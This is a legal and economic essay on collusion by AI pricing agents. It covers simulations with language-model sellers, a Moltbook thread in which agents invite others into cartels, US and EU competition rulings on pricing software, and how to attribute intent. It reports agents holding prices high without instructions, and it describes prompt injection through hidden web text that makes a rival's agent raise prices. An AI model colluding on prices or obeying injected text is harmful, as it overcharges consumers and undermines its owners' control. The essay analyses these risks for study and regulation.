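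The evidence from Amazon is closer to tacit collusion. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), a 2022 study by Musolff documented repricing patterns consistent with tacit collusion among Amazon sellers. However, price patterns alone do not show whether a person or the software devised the strategy. The British poster sellers wrote the instructions for their repricing software, and other sellers could write rules that discourage price cuts without contacting anyone. That would be Ezrachi and Stucke's predictable agent scenario rather than autonomous collusion.

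Calder-Wang and Kim study landlords in the United States who use the same supplier's rental software. The more than 20 lawsuits that Clark and Ershov count against RealPage in 2022 and 2023 also concern landlords who share a supplier's system. Higher rents in these cases would be evidence about a shared system, not about autonomous collusion.

### Agents with different patience or information

Simulations usually pair identical agents, whereas real competitors have different software, data and goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether high prices survive such differences. They began with the theory of the repeated game, in which a high price lasts only if every seller is patient enough. For the two hotels, the discount factor must be at least 0.45. If a rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, the condition becomes

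δ ≥ 1,350 / (1,350 + 1,650 × ρ).

The minimum discount factor rises to about 0.62 with an even chance of detection and about 0.89 with a 10 per cent chance. Hotels that reprice every night have a discount factor of about 0.9997, so they would meet the condition even with a 1 per cent chance of detecting a price cut. In theory, therefore, collusion can survive some differences between sellers. For example, a seller with a discount factor of 0.5 and one with 0.99 could both keep to the high price.

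The experiments used a much larger difference in patience. Keppo and colleagues ran pricing agents on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an openly available language model, in the market that Calvano and colleagues had designed. They told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones to use 0, which gives future profits no weight. In another test, one agent could not see its rival's past prices. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and ended a run early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds.

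| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price of 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one without the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one on a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Patient language model against a trained Q-learning agent | 1.51 | 2% |
| The same, but the Q-learning agent keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |

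When only one of the two agents was impatient or lacked data, prices fell considerably but stayed above the competitive level. The Q-learning results probably understate the collusion, because prices never settled and Keppo and colleagues therefore reported the lower of the two sellers' prices in the last round instead of an average.

Keppo and colleagues also overstate how much collusion weakens when there are more than three sellers. Three patient agents charged 2.00 on average, four charged 1.63, and the lowest price among five was 1.51. The paper compared all of these with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and reported increases of 36, 11 and 3 per cent. But the competitive price falls as sellers enter. In the paper's demand formula it is about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five, so the increases are roughly 46, 23 and 15 per cent. The price of 2.00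 is exactly what a monopolist owning all three products would charge, although the agents might have chosen it because it is a round number.

A smaller set of tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave more extreme results. Two patient agents charged 2.31, so far above the monopoly price of 1.92 that it costs the sellers money too. Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one lowered the average price only to 2.00. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient agents to avoid collusion, the price fell to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1. These agents respond to instructions but overshoot in both directions, and a competent profit-maximiser would choose neither 2.31 nor 1.04.

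### Agents from different developers

Lee kept the instructions and information the same and changed the language models. Each market had four sellers running on the cheapest models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. The sellers could not communicate and saw only the last 20 rounds. Lee ran each of eleven model combinations 20 times, for 200 rounds per run, and measured the results over the last 50 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Profit gain is again measured on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

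| Sellers in the market | Profit gain | Average price | Runs with settled prices, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
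| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Overall, the mixed markets were not significantly less profitable than the uniform ones. The choice of models mattered much more. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both stopped adjusting after about 30 rounds, so prices often stayed where they were at that point. DeepSeek sellers paired with Gemini reached prices they rarely reached among themselves.

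The sellers that kept prices up did not earn the most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The small discount won DeepSeek more sales, and its profit gain was 0.87 against Gemini's 0.59. In pairings, DeepSeek also earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order for the market with one seller of each kind, but Claude is slightly ahead of DeepSeek in the figures for that market. If a court wanted to divide blame between the seller that kept prices up and the seller that profited most, it would be dividing it between different firms.

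These high prices were probably not all collusion. After round 30, Gemini sellers that a rival had just undercut lowered their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 per cent. That is weak punishment, and inattention explains much of the stability at least as well as collusion does. In four of the Gemini runs, all four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but the price held only because none of them tried cutting it, which would have earned any one of them far more.

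Lee's individual comparisons are also uncertain. After correction for the number of tests, only the market with one seller of each kind differed reliably from markets where all sellers were the same kind, and only on one of the two statistical tests. Combining Gemini and GPT raised profit in one batch of ten runs and lowered it in the other.

Keppo and colleagues recommend algorithmic diversity as a safeguard for buyers, while Lee finds that mixing models has no general effect. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two experiments mostly varied different things. Keppo and colleagues changed an agent's goal or information, or replaced the agent with a Q-learning program. Their closest equivalent to Lee's experiment paired a larger and a smaller language model, and prices stayed high, as they did in several of Lee's mixed markets. In both experiments, a single kind of agent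 could also keep the whole market from settling (the Q-learning program in Keppo and colleagues' experiment and GPT-5 nano in Lee's). It therefore seems unwise to rely on rivals buying from different suppliers, since a new supplier's agent might either disrupt the high price or raise it.

The experiments also differ on who leads. Keppo and colleagues call the larger model the leader because it held a steady high price early on while the smaller one experimented. In the run they describe in detail, however, the larger model later moved to about 1.75 while the smaller stayed near 1.80, so the leader ended up undercutting its follower. Lee found the reverse with Gemini and DeepSeek.

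### The Moltbook thread

AI agents have discussed cartels openly outside the laboratory. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened at the end of January 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a thread titled "Stop Building Tools. Start Building Cartels" appeared there on 5 February. The agent that started the thread proposed that agents vote for one another's posts and use the resulting reputation points, called karma, to launch a shared digital token. It predicted that five to ten cartels would dominate the "agent economy" within six months and invited others to join. Other agents posted hundreds of comments within days, and the thread has since disappeared.

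The thread shows that agents can post open invitations to coordinate, addressed to agents with other owners. It is not evidence of a cartel in the legal sense. The agents discussed votes and a token, not the price of anything they sold, and the thread does not establish that anyone carried out the plan. A person may also have asked an agent to write the post. Addleshaw Goddard places the incident in the digital eye scenario but notes that open communication makes the legal problem easier.

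### Is pricing the clearest existing instance?

Algorithmic collusion is well established in simulations. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) rebuilt Calvano and colleagues' program in another programming language and confirmed their results. Several language models have also kept prices high without instructions to collude. However, Calvano and colleagues, Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues and Lee all used essentially the same invented market, so their experiments would not reveal whether the result depends on some feature of that market.

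The evidence from real markets is much weaker. The German study does not support the claim about petrol stations in *A Criminology of Machines*, because it does not show that the programs were independent or what they had learned. Brambilla's opposite view is closer to the evidence, if a documented case means one where somebody has examined the agents. Pricing may well be the best-studied candidate for unplanned harm between AI agents, but calling it the clearest existing instance treats a simulation result as if economists had observed it in a market.

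A competition authority could learn much more than economists can from prices alone. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use, which would show whether neighbouring stations share a supplier. They also suggest that authorities run the programs in simulated markets, which could reveal whether a program punishes price cuts.

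## Does competition law reach agents that coordinate when no person agreed?

An investigator who ran both hotels' pricing agents in a simulated market might find that each one punishes price cuts. That would explain how the price stays at 130, but it might not prove that anyone broke the law, because a high price is not illegal in itself in the United States or the European Union. Both prohibit rivals from coordinating in certain ways, and judges developed those prohibitions for coordination between people.

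### What counts as an agreement in the United States

Judges require an agreement because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states, described this meeting of minds as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

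A plaintiff must also show that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably. Price-fixing agreements between competitors meet this requirement automatically because they are illegal per se, while courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. Both standards apply only to agreements, so a plaintiff loses without showing an agreement, no matter how high the price.

Rivals do not make an agreement merely by charging the same high price, even if each knows what the other is doing and takes it into account. Lawyers call this conduct conscious parallelism, and courts allow it because they do not want to punish a firm for a decision it made alone. It is also hard to see what a court could order, since a judge can forbid two managers to discuss prices but could hardly forbid Hotel A to look at the rates on Hotel B's website.

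Cartel members rarely leave direct proof, so plaintiffs may ask a court to infer an agreement from parallel conduct together with "plus factors", facts that point to an agreement rather than independent choices. The Third Circuit names three kinds without ruling out others: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational for a firm facing competition, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

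The court acknowledged that the first two may prove little in a market with few sellers. Tacit collusion can produce both. A plaintiff in such a market therefore usually needs further evidence, which in the recent software cases has been the exchange of private data.

### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued casino-hotels that used the same pricing software, which Rainmaker developed and Cendyn bought in 2019. The software recommends room rates and can load them directly into a hotel's booking system. In both cases the hotels asked the court to dismiss the suit before hearing evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they make a violation plausible.

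Judge Bea (2025) wrote the opinion in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* when the Las Vegas case reached the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. The guests had originally claimed that the hotels agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations, which would have been a hub-and-spoke conspiracy with a rim. The trial court dismissed that claim, and the guests abandoned their appeal on it. The appeals court therefore ruled only on their other claim, that the separate licence contracts between Cendyn and each hotel had together raised prices.

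A licence contract is an agreement, so this claim avoided the usual difficulty of proving one. But Bea held that the contracts did not restrain competition for hotel rooms. They obliged Cendyn to provide software and the hotels to pay for it, while each hotel remained free to set its own rates and use other products. He compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, who can affect a hotel's profits without helping to supply rooms. He wrote that, under the guests' theory, a hotel might have to defend its room rates because it had hired someone to paint the dining room. Having found no restraint, the court did not need to apply the rule of reason.

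Two of his footnotes limit the ruling. In one, he wrote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others, which the guests had not alleged. In the other, he left open whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to an outside company. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026.

In the Atlantic City case, the trial judge dismissed the guests' claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, finding no such agreement, but the Third Circuit reversed that decision on 29 July 2026, reviving the claim. According to the complaint, the software continuously collected each hotel's private prices and occupancy figures and processed them along with the same data from competing hotels to recommend a rate. The hotels accepted the recommendation 90 per cent of the time. They could override it, but Cendyn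 reserved overrides for "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it used them.

The complaint also alleges that each hotel understood that its recommended rates drew on private data from all of them, and that the others understood this too. Each could therefore expect its rivals not to undercut it. The court's reasoning relies heavily on this mutual knowledge, because it could turn several contracts with Cendyn into a commitment among the hotels.

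To support this, the guests cited market figures showing that between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8 per cent while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. Casinos have an extra reason to fill their rooms because guests also gamble. A Cendyn executive had also encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". Judge McKee wrote for the court that high rates in these conditions supported an inference of collusion and that "we can think of no other explanation".

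Tacit collusion is another explanation for the high rates, as the two-hotel example shows. Suppose each guest also brings in 50 of profit at the gaming tables. Each hotel then earns 11,900 a night when both charge 130, and 11,000 when both charge 100. A hotel that undercuts alone earns 16,500, so the one-night gain from a price cut grows from 1,350 to 4,600. The hotels can still sustain 130 without an agreement if their discount factor is at least 4,600/5,500, or about 0.84, by the earlier calculation for grim-trigger strategies. Hotels that reprice every night have discount factors far above that. Gambling income therefore makes the high rates more surprising but does not rule out an innocent origin.

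A footnote in the opinion weakens the argument further. It cites state figures showing that gambling made up about 72 per cent of the casinos' total revenue in the 2017 report and about 55 per cent in the 2019 report. A casino that depends less on gambling has less reason to sell rooms cheaply. But the guests did not have to rule out such explanations at this stage, and the court also relied on the alleged data exchange.

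The hotels also argued that their conduct was not parallel, because they had adopted the software at different times over fourteen years. The court answered that the relevant conduct was their continued use of it. In note 91 it added that AI tools adapt to new data, so collusion may begin later, when other competitors start to share their private data with the software. This helps plaintiffs, who need not show that the firms all signed up at the same time, but the court was still describing rivals who give their data to one system.

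McKee emphasised that the court was making no finding about how the software works. The guests will face a higher burden at the next stage, when they must support their allegations with evidence. If Cendyn kept each hotel's data separate, the guests will lose much of their case for an agreement.

### How far the rulings conflict

Lawyers disagree about whether the two appeals court rulings conflict. Alston & Bird (2026) calls the result a split over a nearly identical case. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) suggests it could lead to Supreme Court review. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that the rulings can largely be reconciled because the Las Vegas guests abandoned the claim that succeeded in Atlantic City and did not allege that Cendyn pooled data.

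Arnold & Porter has the better legal argument. The Ninth Circuit never decided whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with each other, and Judge Bea wrote that it would "undoubtedly" violate Section 1 if competing hotels agreed to follow a third party's pricing recommendations. The Third Circuit disagrees directly with the trial judge in Nevada, who dismissed the first claim. The trial judge in New Jersey had followed that dismissal.

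The facts were more alike than the law firm's comparison suggests. Both complaints mention a 90 per cent acceptance rate, although the Las Vegas figure came from Cendyn's marketing and the court had no precise rate for the hotels. Both also say hotel staff needed permission to override a recommendation. Even the difference over pooled data depends partly on how judges read the Atlantic City complaint. The New Jersey trial judge found no allegation of pooling in it, but the Third Circuit found one in several paragraphs.

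The judges also drew different conclusions from similar behaviour. Bea wrote that a hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusts them or finds them convenient, and that accepting lower occupancy for higher profit is ordinary business. The Third Circuit treated both as evidence of an agreement. The Ninth Circuit might therefore give the same evidence less weight if it had to decide a properly argued rim claim.

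Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that such claims can survive a motion to dismiss if plaintiffs allege that competitors contributed private, sensitive data, which the supplier pooled to recommend prices. Arnold & Porter lists trial court decisions that let claims proceed against RealPage and Yardi, another supplier of rental software, but also a March 2026 decision that dismissed a claim against the hotel-data company Amadeus. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, summarising an analysis by the law firm Paul Weiss, adds that courts and regulators may treat using rivals' data to train a pricing model differently from using it to produce a particular recommendation.

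Santoni (2026), in *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit*, reported on 5 October that the Third Circuit had refused the Atlantic City hotels' request to reconsider its decision. The case returns to the trial court unless the Supreme Court intervenes.

### The two hotels in an American court

Suppose a guest who paid 130 sues Hotels A and B for price fixing. The guest has no direct evidence of an agreement, because the managers have never communicated and the agents have only read public room rates. The guest can easily show parallel conduct, since both hotels raised their rates from 100 to 130 and kept them there.

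The guest then needs plus factors. Both hotels had a motive, as each earns 1,650 more a night at the higher price, but that is true of any two hotels with few other competitors. Each also gives up an extra 1,350 tonight by not cutting its price, but this is not conduct against its own interest, because the other hotel would probably cut its price too on the following nights. The sudden rise in rates is suspicious, but the purchase of new software explains it without any contact between the hotels. The hotels exchanged no assurances or private data, so the claim fails for lack of an agreement.

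Tests showing that both agents punish price cuts would show only tacit collusion, which is lawful, so they would not be enough for the claim to succeed. The hotels' lawyers might even present the same tests as proof that no agreement was necessary.

The guest could instead challenge each hotel's contract with its supplier, as the Las Vegas guests did, but that claim would be weaker here because the hotels use two unrelated suppliers. If a contract obliged Hotel A to charge whatever its agent chose, the case would raise the question about binding delegation that Bea left open. The contract would still bind Hotel A to its supplier, not to Hotel B, and the Ninth Circuit refused to add separate contracts together when none of them restrained competition by itself.

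The Third Circuit's Atlantic City ruling left the rule tolerating tacit collusion unchanged, and it distinguished Cendyn's alleged system from programs that firms use "separately and independently" to compete with each other. A few sentences in the ruling might still encourage the guest. The court wrote that AI software can let competitors coordinate prices "without ever communicating with each other". It also noted that rivals who rely on conscious parallelism have traditionally had to interpret uncertain signals, and that algorithms can solve this problem. This is a reasonable argument for changing the rule, since the law tolerated tacit collusion partly because it rarely worked well.

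The court also quoted a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, the former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. If a man named Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and tell each one what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either. Goodwin's *Antitrust Authorities Rethink Coordination For The Digital Age* (2025) reports that the Justice Department increasingly uses this test, which looks at effects rather than intent. No one fills Bob's role in the case of the two hotels, because each hotel has its own adviser and neither adviser has received anything from the rival that it could not read on a public website.

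### Concerted practices in the European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. An agreement requires the firms to want the same course of conduct and to express this in some form. A concerted practice requires less, and the EU's Court of Justice defined it in a 1972 judgment against Imperial Chemical Industries as coordination between firms that "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition".

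In *Suiker Unie*, a 1975 case about sugar producers, the court explained that firms can engage in a concerted practice without working out a plan. Direct or indirect contact can be enough if its purpose or effect is to influence a competitor's conduct or to reveal what a firm intends to do. Brambilla explains that the law then presumes that firms act on such contact while they remain in the market. An authority without evidence of contact can rely on the firms' market behaviour only if a concerted practice is the sole plausible explanation for it.

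The sugar judgment also protects a firm's right to adapt intelligently to what its competitors are doing and what it expects them to do. Hotel A can therefore charge 130 because it expects Hotel B to match any cut, but it cannot lawfully tell B's manager that it will stay at 130 if B does.

*Eturas* is the main European ruling on coordination through software. The operator of a booking system shared by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts, then changed the software to apply it. The agencies had not necessarily spoken to one another. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they publicly distanced themselves from it, reported it to the authorities or produced other evidence against the presumption, such as proof that they had systematically given discounts above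 the cap. Evidence that the operator had sent the message was not enough by itself to prove that an agency knew what it said.

Silence could thus count as consent, but only because the agencies had received a message to consent to. The two managers have received no such message, and a rate on a public website is an offer to guests. If reading it counted as forbidden contact, firms would have little right left to adapt to their rivals. A concerted practice is also not the only plausible explanation for a price of 130, since the agents could have reached it by trial and error. The European claim therefore fails on the requirement of contact or, if it survives that, on the requirement that the firms act "knowingly".

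The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how it applies Article 101 to cooperation between competitors, make Hotel A responsible for what its agent did, but they do not make the agent's conduct unlawful. *Agentic AI*, by Prompers, Ford and colleagues, quotes a passage from the Guidelines comparing an algorithm to an employee or a consultant working under a firm's direction. Because the algorithm "remains under the firm's control", the firm is liable for pricing that the algorithm informed. The same passage starts from the principle that practices illegal offline will probably be illegal online too, but two human managers could lawfully have reached 130 by watching each other's public rates.

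### Could Article 101 stretch further?

Brambilla accepts that current law does not cover autonomous algorithmic collusion, and argues that courts should interpret Article 101 more broadly. On her reading, agents make indirect contact when their pricing reveals their strategies to each other. If both then recognise coordination as the best way to reach their targets and respond accordingly, that could count as a form of mental consensus. She considers "knowingly" the hardest requirement to meet, but suggests that agents might satisfy it by recognising that coordination is the best strategy and taking part in it.

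Her strongest reason is that the law's tolerance of tacit collusion rests on assumptions about human sellers. Economists expected tacit collusion mainly in markets with a few large firms, but fast and constant monitoring might let software sustain it among more sellers. The simulations give this some support, since Calvano and colleagues' agents kept more than half of the possible extra profit even with four sellers. She also argues that the treaty's purpose, protecting competition and consumers, should guide how courts apply a rule from 1958 to new technology.

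She cites a 2023 judgment about Meta as a precedent for such flexibility. In it, the Court of Justice allowed breaches of data protection law to count in a competition case. But that case concerned Article 102, which restricts what a dominant firm may do by itself, so it does not show that a court may drop Article 101's requirement of coordination between firms.

The wider reading of "contact" would also cover much ordinary business. Brambilla argues that a single reaction between two agents could be enough. A shop whose software matched a rival's price once might then have engaged in a concerted practice, even though competition often lowers prices through price matching. Prompers and colleagues mention fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, so firms would need a clearer way to tell lawful matching from unlawful coordination.

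Her reading of "knowingly" would make liability depend on what the agents had learned. It might cover a language model that writes about keeping prices high to avoid a price war. It is harder to apply to a Q-learning agent, whose table contains only profit estimates, and it cannot apply to agents that ignore their rivals, which Wu and Zeevi showed can also end up with high prices. Guests would pay the same overcharge in all three cases, but only the language model would have produced anything that looks like recognition.

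### Changing one fact at a time

Small changes to the example lead to very different legal results, even if the price and the nightly overcharge of 5,100 stay the same. The table assumes nothing else changes.

| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Both hotels use one supplier, which keeps their data separate | Probably no agreement | Probably no concerted practice |
| The supplier pools their private data, and both managers know | A court may infer an agreement | Probably a concerted practice |
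| The agents send each other messages about prices | Unsettled | Contact exists, but "knowingly" is unsettled |
| Each manager notices the pattern and carries on | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| The managers tell each other that they will carry on | Agreement | Concerted practice |

Using the same supplier is not enough to establish an agreement, as the Las Vegas ruling shows. If the supplier pools the hotels' private booking data to recommend prices, the case starts to resemble the one in Atlantic City, and the managers' knowledge becomes crucial. If Manager A believes that the software uses only A's own bookings, A has not knowingly relied on B's participation, and it is hard to infer a common commitment. To support that inference, the high rate at which managers accept the recommended prices would also need an explanation other than trust in a good product.

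Courts can condemn pooling data more easily than separate learning because a firm has little legitimate reason to let its competitors benefit from its private booking data. But pooling does not necessarily do more harm. The two hotels' separate agents can reach a price of 130 using only public prices, so the law distinguishes between the two kinds of conduct even though both may lead to equally high prices.

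Suppose the agents share a chat channel, and A's agent proposes a minimum rate of 130 and B's agent accepts, as some of the language models did in the simulated auction. If the managers had written these messages, they would be strong evidence of an agreement in the United States and of a concerted practice in Europe. Since neither manager knows about them, an American court would have to decide whether an exchange between two programs can be a meeting of minds between two firms. In Europe, the messages provide the contact that was missing, and the Horizontal Guidelines' comparison of a pricing algorithm to an employee helps to attribute them to the hotels. An authority would still have to establish that a person or a program acted knowingly.

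Competitors could coordinate through prompt injection, which Prompers and colleagues describe as hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as white text on a white web page. In their example, competitors knowingly plant such text to make each other's agents raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. If both managers take part, they are colluding covertly. If only firm B's manager hides the text and firm A's agent obeys it without A noticing, B has tried to influence a competitor's pricing, but A looks more like a victim than a partner. Under *Eturas*, an authority would have to show that A knew of the message before treating A's silence as consent.

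Suppose the agents never exchange messages, but both managers eventually realise that neither hotel undercuts the other, and each leaves the agent running because profits are good. Harrington describes a similar case, in which two managers independently keep their learning programs. Under American law, the managers' awareness makes no essential difference, because conscious parallelism is lawful. Bea wrote that the Las Vegas hotels would not have violated Section 1 even if each had known that its competitors were using the software.

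In Europe, the managers' position is less like that of the travel agencies in *Eturas* than their knowledge might suggest. The agencies knew of an announced restriction that applied to all of them, while the managers know only how prices have behaved. The managers also have no obvious way to distance themselves publicly. If Manager A announced how A's agent would price from now on, that could reveal A's intentions to B, which the rule against contact is meant to prevent. A could safely report the pattern to the competition authority or change the agent without comment, though nothing in Article 101 clearly requires either.

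A short conversation between the managers would change the result. Suppose they meet at a trade fair, and B's manager mentions that B's agent has settled at 130 and will stay there. If A's manager promises to do the same, they have exchanged assurances of common action. The hotels now have an agreement, even if their agents keep charging the same prices as before.

### No ruling yet on separately run agents

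In December 2025, Goodwin wrote that no case had yet tested business practices involving decisions by AI agents, and there is no known ruling since then on separately run pricing agents that coordinated by themselves. The Atlantic City decision and the RealPage litigation both concern shared software. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a further proposed settlement with the Justice Department in the RealPage litigation.

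Pleading rules may help keep such cases out of court in the United States. The Third Circuit accepted that the guests could not explain how Cendyn's proprietary software worked before they had access to it. They got the chance to seek that access because they could already point to a common supplier and an alleged exchange of data. A guest of Hotels A and B could point only to two high prices, so a court would probably dismiss the case before the guest could inspect either agent, even if the agents' logs contained messages about keeping the price at 130.

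## Whose state of mind counts when the agents found the plan themselves?

Suppose a court lets the guest's case against Hotels A and B go ahead, and the guest obtains both agents' logs, the managers' emails and the suppliers' design documents. No person in these records proposes joining the rival in keeping the price at 130. The court must then decide whose knowledge or purpose to examine. Its answer matters for a criminal conviction in the United States, for the European requirement that firms act "knowingly", and for any new law that depends on intention, but it cannot create an agreement where there was none.

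### The person who relied on the system

Daniel Glad, who leads criminal enforcement in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in a speech of 14 May 2026, *Old Crime, New Code*, that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". He looks to what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, not to who wrote the code. He described the Sherman Act as a general intent crime, which means that prosecutors must prove that a defendant meant to do the forbidden act, but not that the defendant knew it was a crime, so a lawyer's approval is no defence.

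This helps a prosecutor only if there is a forbidden act. Manager A deliberately bought a pricing agent and left it running, but neither act is a crime. The crime would be agreeing on prices with a competitor, which A never meant to do.

*United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) concerned plasterboard manufacturers that had checked price concessions with each other. The trial judge's instructions had let the jury presume wrongful intent from an effect on prices. The U.S. Supreme Court held that intent is part of the crime and that prosecutors must prove it with evidence. It also held that, for carefully planned conduct, it is enough that the defendant knew what consequences to expect, even without wanting them. A prosecutor therefore could not ask a jury to presume criminal intent from a room rate of 130, but could rely on proof that two managers knew what an agreement between them would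 do to prices.

In Glad's example, two competitors feed confidential data into a shared pricing model and follow its recommendations, and each understands that its data will shape what the other receives. He also asked what changes when a "conspirator" sends out an autonomous agent to coordinate with other conspirators, but in that case too, people have conspired before the agent acts.

His test might even help the two managers. He said the intent of the head of a business depends on whether that person knowingly used a system to do what they could not lawfully do directly. Tacit collusion between people is lawful, so A and B have only delegated something they were free to do themselves.

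Glad added that he was not previewing a charging theory. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ Antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases* (2026), the Division has yet to bring a criminal case involving an algorithmic pricing tool. That overlooks the 2015 case against David Topkins over poster prices, although that case began with an agreement between people.

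*United States v. Thomas J. Gillen*, a case about coal prices, is an example of knowing reliance on someone else. A sales representative took part in price agreements at meetings and reported back to Gillen, the company's president. The trial court found that Gillen knew of and approved the agreements, and convicted him as a knowing participant. On appeal, Gillen used the *Gypsum* ruling to argue that prosecutors should have had to prove intent separately. Manager A would be in a similar position if the agent reported each morning that it had agreed a minimum rate with B's agent, and A approved, but in the test case the agent reports only a price and a profit.

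### The programmer

In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore courts had to decide whose knowledge counts when software acts alone. In April 2017 a fault stopped the program that supplied most of the offers on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange then automatically closed some customers' positions by buying the currency ether at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software offered ether at about 10 bitcoin each, far above the market rate, whenever other offers ran out.

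Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew it, which can undo a contract under Singapore law. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were complete.

The trial judge at the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) compared the software to a kitchen blender. He wrote that such programs "have no mind of their own", so he examined what the programmer, Mr Boonen, knew when writing the relevant code. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) agreed that the programmer's knowledge mattered, but it also counted anything he learned up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise, the test would miss someone who discovered a problem later and let the program run to profit from it.

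The majority asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and whether he had meant to exploit that. He had foreseen that such trades might happen and that an error was one possible cause, but his main aim was to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The majority held that this foresight was not enough.

The case concerned mistakes in contracts, so it is only an analogy for the hotels. The equivalent question is whether the programmer knew that the agent would keep prices high with a rival's agent, and built it for that purpose. A programmer who types in the four-row rule for punishing price cuts knows what it does, but the programmer of a Q-learning agent does not choose the numbers in its table. That programmer may have read that such agents often reach high prices in simulations, but by the majority's reasoning, knowing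 that this is possible would not be enough.

The Singapore judges confined their reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. They could examine Boonen's mind because he had chosen the price himself. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* also separates programs by whether they are deterministic, but this is not quite the right distinction. A Q-learning agent that has stopped exploring and updating is deterministic, because it charges the same price every time it is in the same situation, yet its programmer never chose the punishment it learned.

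Lord Mance, dissenting from the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. He thought any trader would obviously have recognised a serious error. His test works well for absurd results, such as the textbook whose price reached $23 million on Amazon. It is less useful for the hotels, because a reasonable hotelier who saw a room rate of 130 would probably see good business.

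A program's design can still show what somebody wanted. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) upheld a futures trader's conviction for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts. Coscia's software placed a small order that he wanted filled and much larger ones on the other side of the market, which moved the price. It cancelled the large orders after a few milliseconds, as soon as someone accepted part of them, or once the small order had gone through. He made $1.4 million in about ten weeks.

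The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". On one exchange, about 52 per cent of his small orders were filled but only 0.5 per cent of his large ones. Coscia's explanation was "That's just how it was programmed." Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* notes that the court treated the cancellation rules themselves as evidence of intent.

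Those rules revealed Coscia's purpose because he had commissioned them. If an expert finds that Hotel A's agent punishes price cuts, the finding shows only what training produced. But suppliers also make choices during training. Suppose A's supplier trains 100 versions of the agent against copies of themselves. Sixty versions compete, 40 hold the price at 130, and the supplier sells one of the 40. An engineer has then selected an agent that punishes price cuts, even though no engineer wrote that behaviour. If the engineer's notes give the high joint price as the reason for the choice, they resemble the testimony against Coscia. If the supplier compared only profits and never looked at how the agents earned them, the notes show only that it wanted a profitable product.

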